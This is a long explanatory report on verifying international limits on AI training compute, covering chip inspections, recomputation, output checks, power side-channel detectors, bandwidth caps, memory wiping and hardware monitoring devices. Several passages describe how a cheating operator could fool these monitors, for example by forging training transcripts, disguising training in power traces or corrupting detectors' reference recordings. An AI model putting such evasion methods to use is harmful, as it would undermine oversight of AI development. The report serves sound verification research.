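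Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose keeping records outside the chips instead. Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world would hash all data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of the data centre.

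### How many chips do inspectors have to check?

The inspectors draw chips at random from the register. For each one, they check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. They can do this on site or, if the operator doesn't want them in the building, the operator can send the servers to a neutral place. The operator must then produce a transcript that explains every hash. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

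Suppose that a share u of the chips took part in an undeclared run, and that each of those chips holds evidence of it with probability v. To find at least one with probability p, the inspectors need to check n chips, where

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − u × v)

If 2% of the chips took part and all of those chips hold evidence, 149 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. In the example, 2% is 2,000 chips, which could do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the month, twice the limit.

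In practice, some guilty chips would hold no evidence. Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and a snapshot counts as evidence only if it was taken after the run passed the limit. In the example, that leaves about 15 days in which a chip could take such a snapshot. Just under 80% of the guilty chips would hold evidence, and inspectors would need about 190 checks. A run that stopped just above the limit would probably escape detection, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, inspectors have to test for a lower limit than the real one.

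A cheater might try using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the chips go through more rounds of inspection. Spreading a run over several companies' chips works better, since the run then uses only a tiny share of each company's chips. To counter this, inspectors have to treat all the world's chips as one pool.

Detecting a violation by inspecting chips can take many checks. Shavit's full formula assumes that a cheater runs its chips at full rated speed and so needs fewer of them. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a world stock of 20 million H100s, a 90% chance of detection requires about 1.5 million checks a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 1,500 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,500 checks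 would be enough, and two inspectors could do them.

### Running part of the work again

The inspectors next test whether the transcripts are true. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they randomly choose some segments of training between neighbouring checkpoints. They repeat each segment from its earlier checkpoint with the recorded data, then compare the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. If a transcript has 10,000 segments, repeating 149 adds about 1.5% to the compute. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

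Operators are unlikely to hand over their weights and data, so the recomputation takes place in a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and that is cut off from outside networks. The operator loads the transcript, and the cluster checks that it matches the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports only whether they passed. It can also check the transcript against the agreed rules, for instance by adding up the run's total FLOP.

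A dishonest operator would try to write a false transcript that leads to the right weights. It could falsely claim that a snapshot of a partly trained model shows the random numbers the model started from. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent both, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that inspectors can reproduce using a known random-number generator and a short seed.

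Other forgeries are harder to stop. An operator could join the records of two different runs, leaving only one false segment among 10,000. Checking 149 segments at random would have a 1.5% chance of finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment. One, from experiments by Choi and colleagues in 2023, checks whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. Inspectors also have to examine the code, because "training" code could simply overwrite the weights with answers stored in the data.

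Nobody has proved that any version of recomputation is secure. Jia and colleagues proposed the original test in 2021 so that developers could prove they owned a model, and other researchers soon found ways to fool it. A state might be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the forbidden run. But it would have to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the inspectors planned to use, and Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret for this reason.

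### Why repeated runs differ

Even an honest training run doesn't produce exactly the same numbers when repeated. Chips round their intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. If a chip kept only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, because it would round down twice, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many jobs the chip is handling at once.

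During training, these small differences grow, since each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Inspectors therefore repeat short segments and accept any result within a set distance of the recorded one. A wider tolerance fails fewer honest operators but makes forgery easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that in some training experiments the noise was small compared with the signs of cheating. This is encouraging, but the experiments didn't cover the largest runs.

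Rounding also affects the chatbot, which supposedly used over 99% of the chip time in the example. In an earlier study, one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with the random element in its choice of words switched off. An inspector who demanded an exact match would often accuse an honest company.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the answers token by token. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, they get the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match. Where the tokens differ, the inspector measures how far the total for the operator's token falls below the total for the inspector's own choice. Rounding produces small gaps even when the operator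 is honest, so the inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest runs. The inspector can also process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models whose weights they had compressed to four bits each so that they would take less computing power to run. With 300 tokens, it distinguished compressed models from uncompressed ones almost perfectly. A company could otherwise evade a training limit by running a compressed chatbot, claiming to have run the full one, and training a secret model in the time it saved. The method is weaker when the inspector's chips differ from the operator's. With a mix of two chip types, it still detected large changes to one model but struggled to detect a slight increase in the randomness of its answers.

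If the answer matches, the declared model probably produced it, but the match doesn't show how many chips were needed or what the other chips were doing.

### Could mathematics replace the inspector?

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. In principle, an operator could attach one to each training run, so nobody would need a trusted cluster. Shavit rejected the idea in 2023 because the proofs took far too much computation.

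Proofs still take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single token of output from a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training, but only a light form that adjusts a small set of added weights. Its proofs take about 17 to 31 seconds per training step. At the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps takes 47 hours, although a laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second.

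*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the computation needed to prove each training step by proving something about the finished model. Its proof covers one pass of data through the model, so a longer training run takes no more computation to certify, and it handles models about a hundred times larger than those handled by the earlier systems in the paper's comparison. But the proof leaves out the training steps, so it can't show how many there were, and a compute limit depends on that number.

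Even with faster proofs, inspectors would still have to check for unreported training, because a perfect proof that the company trained the model it reported doesn't show whether it also trained a second one.

### Accounting for the rest of the month

To rule out a second run, inspectors can add up the declared work and check whether enough chip time is left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. In the example, the inspectors have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP fits into the last 1%. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take up 96% of the month's chip-hours, and inspectors would detect it even with rough accounts, unless the company spread the run over several sites or months.

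Reaching 99% would be very hard. Inspectors can't easily tell how efficiently chips are working, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If the company said its chips ran the declared work at 40% utilisation when they could have managed 50%, it could finish that work in 80% of the time, leaving 14.4 million chip-hours, enough for a secret run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also declare the same chatbot work twice, or pad its code with calculations that the chips never performed.

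Accounting therefore works best with high limits. For low ones, inspectors need direct evidence of what the chips are doing.

### Can power readings reveal training?

A chip's power use rises and falls in a different pattern during training than during inference. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

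A cheater would try to disguise the pattern. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this to slow training only modestly, perhaps by 20%. They suggested that inspectors read the operator's code once, record the chips' power use during approved work, and investigate any later power use that looks different.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a similar idea on 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from examples of idling and declared inference, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated between inference and secret training, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It depends on good recordings of the declared work, and incomplete or corrupt ones can undermine it.

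The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If each of 100,000 chips had its own detector with that error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm isn't enough to estimate the rate well, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than 100 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for a thousand or more chips raising the alarm together, as they would during a forbidden run, but a software update might set off just as many.

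A power meter for the whole building could detect training without a sensor on every chip. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so the building's power use has a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a tracker that follows this rhythm. In tests on simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

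Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked against the tracker. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the tracker still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. Scher and Thiergart had feared a far smaller increase. However, a run on 2% of the chips would presumably leave a fainter rhythm in a real building's power use.

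Chips also produce internal readings that software can collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses more than 100 hours of these readings to train a classifier. Of its 93 training programs, 59 are disguised as inference or non-AI work. More detailed readings can add a lot of overhead. One system cited in the paper identifies inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds at least 1,200%.

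### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data groups of chips can exchange. When several groups train one model, each group processes part of the training data and then shares its gradients, the corrections it has calculated for the weights. For a large model, the gradients are a huge amount of data. During inference, the groups don't need to exchange data, and only text goes in and out.

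Scher and Thiergart calculate the data rates for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on groups, or "pods", of 128 H100s. Every 6.2 seconds, each pod had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod running the same model for users needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

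Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting each pod's outside connection to 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. That is enough for text, but one exchange of gradients would take 75 days. Developers have learned to train with less communication, so Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater shares gradients 100 times less often and compresses them 100-fold. The pod would still need 13.1 megabytes a second, about 100 times the limit. A further hundredfold cut in communication would let the cheater train within the limit.

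The bandwidth limit requires ordinary network equipment, cameras and inspections, but no access to the company's code. It would interfere with image and video services, which need more bandwidth than text. Loading the model into a pod under the limit would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use these connections to exchange gradients, but each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps in between. In the experiments they cite, problems arose when pods trained alone for more than a few hundred steps.

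A pod can also train a model by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months and 10²⁵ FLOP in about six years. A bandwidth limit is therefore a strong safeguard for a ban set at 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, but a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP would also need smaller pods or some other check.

### Proving that memory is empty

A secret run that lasts for months has to keep its half-trained weights somewhere. If inspectors could make the operator erase them, the run would have to start again. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to check that a device's memory has been erased. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks it to prove that it has stored all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for anything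 else.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which a fast data-centre connection of 400 gigabits a second could fill in under two seconds. But Perito and Tsudik designed their method for small devices, and a data centre has many more places to store a model. The operator could copy the weights to a disk or another server before the test and restore them afterwards. The inspectors would also have to erase that storage or disconnect it from the chips.

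Inspectors could close the gap that bandwidth limits leave by wiping each pod once a day and then letting the operator load only a model whose hash matches the declared one. A pod of 128 H100s can do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day, which is less than half the amount that needs approval under the treaty. A secret run could not build on more than a day's computation unless the operator found another way to save the weights.

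### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

These methods treat training and inference as different activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model writes many answers, which is inference. A program or another model then scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. If writing the answers took 90% of the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a detector that recognised only the weight updates would count only 10²⁴ FLOP as training.

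Reinforcement learning also weakens the defences against false transcripts. Shavit would like operators to commit to their training data before a run starts, which makes forgery much harder, but in reinforcement learning the model generates data during the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that inspectors also can't require a random order for such data. They could still use a method like DiFR to check that a particular checkpoint generated the answers, and recompute the updates separately, but this would require many more checkpoints and records.

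Bandwidth limits are harder to evade. Pods that only generate answers send out ordinary text, which would not raise suspicion, but they need new weights from the pods that update the model. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, sending a full set of Llama's weights would take 75 days. However, the operator could send them during the fast connections every 48 hours, unless inspectors checked what it was loading.

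*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar to separate reliably. Developers are also getting better results from models by using more compute to answer each question. A limit on training alone would not cover this extra compute, even if inspectors could reliably recognise training.

### When inspectors can't be sure

The inspectors can report that the company complied if they can account for nearly all the chip time and the transcripts pass. If no transcript explains a snapshot, that is evidence of a violation. With today's methods and a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, though, the inspectors often couldn't tell whether the company complied. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has several ways to handle inconclusive results.

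The treaty reduces the number of sites that need checking by exempting clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, since a cluster that size would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, 63 exempt clusters contain about 1,000 chips, which could reach that total in a month if they worked together as efficiently as chips in a single cluster. The treaty therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

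Larger clusters would have to move into monitored sites within 120 days. Big data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a company couldn't set chips aside by reporting them as faulty.

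If the inspectors still can't rule out forbidden training, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying what they do while running. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring the power supply, checking for generators on site and perhaps using thermal cameras, all of which they think could be ready in less than a year. A site with 100,000 H100s draws so much power that a secret restart would be hard to miss.

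Switching off a data centre stops the chatbot along with any secret training. It may also stop unrelated computers in the same building, so Scher and colleagues want operators to keep AI chips apart from other machines where possible. A government that abandoned the treaty could switch the chips back on and finish a forbidden run within hours. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more warning, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough for people to keep using them.

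## What equipment would the checks rest on, and could rivals trust it?

Even confirming that a data centre's chips are switched off requires a meter that both sides trust. The operator may fear that a monitoring device is a spying tool, while the inspectors may fear that the operator has tampered with it or is feeding it false readings. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, Cankaya assumes that both fears are justified. In the paper's scenario, the operator is a government working with all its companies to break the agreement in secret, and the inspectors work for a rival government that wants to steal model weights, code and data.

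Neither side can examine the device and be sure it is trustworthy. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

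Inspecting a chip can at least narrow down what it might contain. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a hardware security blog post by bunniestudios, reports that infrared images of a chip with 22-nanometre features can't show single memory cells but can limit how many cells a block of memory could contain. This helps because a designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory without making the chip bigger. AI chips have much finer features, so similar images would presumably reveal less about them.

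Both sides have one advantage against a cheating government, because it wants to stay in the agreement. It has to avoid being caught even once, and a device that goes silent would expose it, so it has to make the device produce believable false records. However, Cankaya concedes that a government could rehearse its attack in secret on a copy of the equipment.

### Features built into the chip

AI chips already have some security features. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. Nvidia's Confidential Computing encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement about the software it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that such statements could eventually cover the compute and data used in training, and how the chips in a cluster are connected. But a signature is only as trustworthy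 as the chip's maker, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia and an American one would have to trust Huawei.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that both countries could help to design and check. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which keeps signed records. Processors on many chips can combine their records into a single claim, such as that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. If anyone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the keys used for signing. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out tiny fuses.

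The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Several governments would have to approve any change to the rules, and chips would stop working unless their owners installed an update every three months or so. A version that only reports would be easier to accept, since it wouldn't let a foreign government switch off anybody's chips.

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public, with both sides monitoring the factories and taking sample devices apart to compare them with the plans. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect a highly secure one to take several years. Cankaya thinks researchers should put very little effort into processors that two rival states can both trust, because taking samples apart helps only if the examiners can recognise sabotage. The altered silicon described above suggests that examiners would sometimes miss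 it.

The full design needs new hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof enclosure.

### Devices outside the chip

Cankaya's design relies mainly on network taps, which send the inspectors hashes of the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, already uses 60 similar devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

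Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps in this position don't directly stop an operator from running secret work. Taps on the cables between the chips would reveal more, but those cables carry far more data, and it is still unclear whether taps can copy it cheaply at full speed.

Power sensors collect less information that an operator would want to keep confidential, but they measure the amount of computation poorly. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much secret work even a perfect power meter would miss, as a share of what the chips could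 do at full speed in the declared format.

In the worst case the share is 116%, which can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format. One way of disguising the work hides at least 41%. If inspectors can also rerun the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepts further restrictions, the share falls to 5.9%. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at full rated speed. If they behaved like A100s, 41% of that would be about 10²⁶ FLOP. The 5.9% share would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 15 times the limit in the draft treaty.

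Sensors that recognise the type of work have a different weakness. Kimpson's detector learns from recordings of permitted work, but the operator controls the chip while inspectors make those recordings. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all of one training run that shared the chip with inference, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work. It still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it on that didn't expose the problem either. Inspectors would need some other way to know what the chip was doing during the recordings.

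Seals and cameras show whether someone has opened or moved the equipment, but not what it computes. Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra and would not rely on them alone against a government.

| Equipment | What it records | Main problem of trust | Works on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Software and model loaded, possibly a log of operations | Inspectors depend on the chip's maker | Only on chips that have them |
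| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Data entering and leaving the chip, and some of its internal state | Both sides depend on the design and the factory | Only in weaker versions |
| Network tap | Traffic between a group of chips and the outside | Operator fears leaks, inspectors fear a way round the tap | Yes |
| Power sensor | Electricity use over time | Inspectors depend on honest reference recordings | Yes |
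| Seals and cameras | Opening or movement of equipment | Inspectors fear forged seals, operator fears what the cameras film | Yes |

### Sharing a device that neither side trusts

Cankaya tries to avoid the need for a mutually trusted chip. In this design, both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which they can examine under a microscope.

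The inspectors supply the tap. When it sends out its hashes, a splitter gives the operator an identical copy, and the operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in small changes to the light, so the operator's own equipment receives each signal and generates a new one to send on at a different time. Another splitter returns a copy to the tap so the inspectors can confirm that the operator did not change the data. A malicious tap could still leak one bit of information with each deliberate failure. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

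The operator might also try to bypass the tap by sending data over radio waves or the building's power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that blocking every leak is unnecessary, because a few kilobits a second is useless for ordinary training spread across sites. At 5 kilobits a second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 41 years to leave the building. But if the operator already had a copy of a model elsewhere, a 10-megabyte file of changes to it would take less than five hours to send. The defence is therefore much better at stopping the theft of a whole model than at stopping small updates.

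Somebody still has to check the original data behind the hashes. Harack and colleagues propose combining narrow-purpose devices in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The devices only gather evidence, so they can be simple enough for both sides to examine. The verified data centre takes in confidential data and releases only the result, like the trusted cluster in Shavit's scheme. Harack and colleagues intend this to work under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that a treaty might cover secret military uses of AI.

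The verified data centre itself contains complex chips, so the original problem recurs there on a smaller scale. Cankaya proposes using at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, with parts from different suppliers. All of them receive the same data, and the result leaves the room only if they agree. The computers could be as small as three racks, which the two sides can guard far more closely than a whole data centre. They need this protection because the inspectors' computer handles the operator's secrets, and Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits from the room could matter.

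A guilty operator could program its computer to reject every unfavourable result. Nothing would then leave the room, but the disagreement would start an investigation. The inspectors could just as easily program their computer to provoke disagreements and harass an honest operator. The third computer would help show which side was at fault, if the rivals could agree on a neutral country to supply it.

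They would also have to agree on where to put the computers. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the operator would have to send its most sensitive data to them. A separate room inside each monitored data centre would keep the data on site, but both sides would have many more rooms to protect.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from researchers at RAND and elsewhere, arranges all these options into six layers:

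- security features in the chips
- network taps
- power meters and other analogue sensors
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The paper groups Petrie and colleagues' device with the network taps because the device's guarantee processor examines data entering and leaving the chip. In principle, a fully developed version of any layer could verify compliance by itself. Today each of the three technical layers can probably be evaded, so the paper recommends using several at once.

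Combining layers helps when they have different weaknesses. A flaw hidden by a dishonest chip maker would defeat the chip's own security features but not a power sensor from another supplier. But if all three technical layers depended on the same guard, one bribe could defeat them all. None of the three would reveal a data centre that the operator never declared, though an employee or a spy might know about it.

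Anyone who knows about a forbidden training run may report it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one report is 33%, and with 200 it is 98%. A government would choose the most loyal people it could find, so the real chances may be much lower. As companies automate more of their research, fewer people need to know. Employees who report their own government to foreign inspectors risk prosecution as spies, so whistleblower programmes would need to offer them strong protection.

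Interviews can help even when nobody volunteers information, because several people would have to tell the same false story to hide a violation, and inspectors can compare their answers with each other and with the technical records. Better lie detectors might make interviews more effective, but the RAND paper warns that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, though they may be unable to show it to third parties without exposing a source. Personnel checks need little new technology, so states could introduce them first. How well they would work depends on how many people a violation would involve and how loyal those people are, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

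### How ready is the equipment?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that optimistic. Interest is wider, though. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the method for checking that a declared model produced a given answer. Amodo also hosts the H200 that Kimpson used. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose data include 680 recordings of disguised work, used an Amodo H200 too. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's main classifier caught only 48% to 88% of one disguised form of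 light fine-tuning that it hadn't been trained on, but that adding a second test for weight updates raised detection to at least 98%. These results are useful, but they come from single chips.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a test site at a government-funded research institute that runs its own computing clusters. The startup's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each. The equipment being tested is supposed to establish where the servers are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute, rather than Lucid, decides how to attack the equipment. Its team will try to fake power readings and signed statements, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the hardware. The results will be public even if the equipment fails.

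One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power readings with an error of no more than 10%. That would be good progress for a pilot, but in the earlier example a forbidden run needed only 1% of the data centre's chip time. A site with 100,000 H100s would have 12,500 such servers, and Lucid says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up from two, and that verifying so many installations is among the hardest parts. It also reports Amodo's grades for the field, which put the physical security of the equipment, the installation of taps and the protection of the computers that repeat the work behind schedule. No one has begun attacking a recomputation system to find its weaknesses. Amodo works in this field and might want it to look good, so the poor grades are fairly believable.

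Timetables vary with the design. Petrie and colleagues expect theirs to take years, as do Harack and colleagues. Cankaya sets a design requirement, not a forecast, that operators could install the equipment within weeks or months using existing parts. The problems Cankaya lists as unsolved include how to power the taps securely and how to build a secure filter for hidden messages in network traffic.

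Cankaya expects operators to accept the equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. IFP says that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $300,000 each, 12,500 servers would cost $3.75 billion, so the monitoring equipment would have to cost less than $375 million, and ideally less than $37.5 million. Running the checks would also take time. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours.

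### A research programme

IFP wrote its recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders. Industry would lead it jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, since a single rack can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. It would also coordinate the building of a complete data centre whose operator could prove how it used the chips.

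The most useful proposal is probably a contest that awards teams prizes for breaking a mock agreement undetected or proving that another team has broken one. Each team would get a small cluster, sign agreements about how to use it and install its own monitoring equipment. The technical layers have had very little testing of this kind, and a method that works on an honest operator may fail against one trying to cheat.

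IFP also wants research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the American military research agency. It cites Project Vela, a programme at DARPA's predecessor that helped the United States monitor the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Only the Americans had to trust Vela's sensors, but China would also have to trust a device inside a Chinese data centre. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to test the pilot data centre for weaknesses. This would improve it, but Chinese officials might suspect the agencies of keeping some weaknesses secret. IFP's proposal that the United States and China prepare verification measures together could therefore matter as much as the hardware.

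Companies have their own reasons to pay for some of this work. Better chip security protects their models from theft, and IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that developers could use the same equipment to prove that a model had passed safety tests without revealing the model's details. Commercial products would still need redesigning to resist tampering by a government that owns the building they are in.

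### Can physical access replace unfinished technology?

IFP thinks governments would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres if they wanted a reliable agreement today. Petrie and colleagues say simpler methods could make their device unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough to accept less security and privacy.

Guards on site can stop anyone from removing chips, watch for unauthorised cables and make sure nobody touches the taps, all without new technology. Cankaya's design needs guards because nobody expects seals and sensors alone to stop a government in the near future. If the chips are supposed to be off, guards and a power meter may be enough.

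Guards can't tell what a running chip is calculating. Without trusted equipment, inspectors would have to read the operator's code and data to find out, as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted allows. Physical access can therefore replace tamper-proof hardware much more easily than it can replace technology that protects secrets during an inspection. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the chips were running the code they had read.

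Physical access also takes a lot of people. Keeping one guard on duty at all times requires a little over four people working 40-hour weeks. Covering the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts with a single guard each would take about 1,400 to 5,600 people, and each side would presumably want its own. An agreement limited to the few dozen largest sites would be far easier to staff but would leave the smaller ones unwatched. For governments that won't let foreign inspectors read their companies' code, the main option today is to switch the chips off. IFP warns that without better equipment, an agreement meant to pace AI development could end up pausing it.

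## How long does a limit on training compute stay meaningful?

Even if inspectors could prove that nobody had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, somebody might still have built the kind of model that the limit was meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a compute limit works only if models trained below it aren't dangerous and if training a dangerous one takes a large cluster that inspectors monitor. Better algorithms, further training, longer running times and copying all make models below the limit more capable. Scattered sites and consumer chips could let people train without a large monitored cluster.

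### Better algorithms

If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, a limit has to fall by a factor of rᵗ over t years to keep covering that capability. With r = 3, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP has to drop to 10²⁴ FLOP after about two years.

Nobody knows r well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

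capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The range is from 1 to 50, mostly because the three families gave very different values of k.

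Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its headline figure of 60 is a weighted average, and the median across capability levels is only 16.

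| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP to become 10²⁴ | Equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years | H100s needed to do that in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²² | 46 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10²² | 10 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for 32 hours |

At tenfold a year, the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could complete the equivalent run in 18 days by the third year. The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. All these estimates rely on the few models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, and developers may tune models to do well on the tests.

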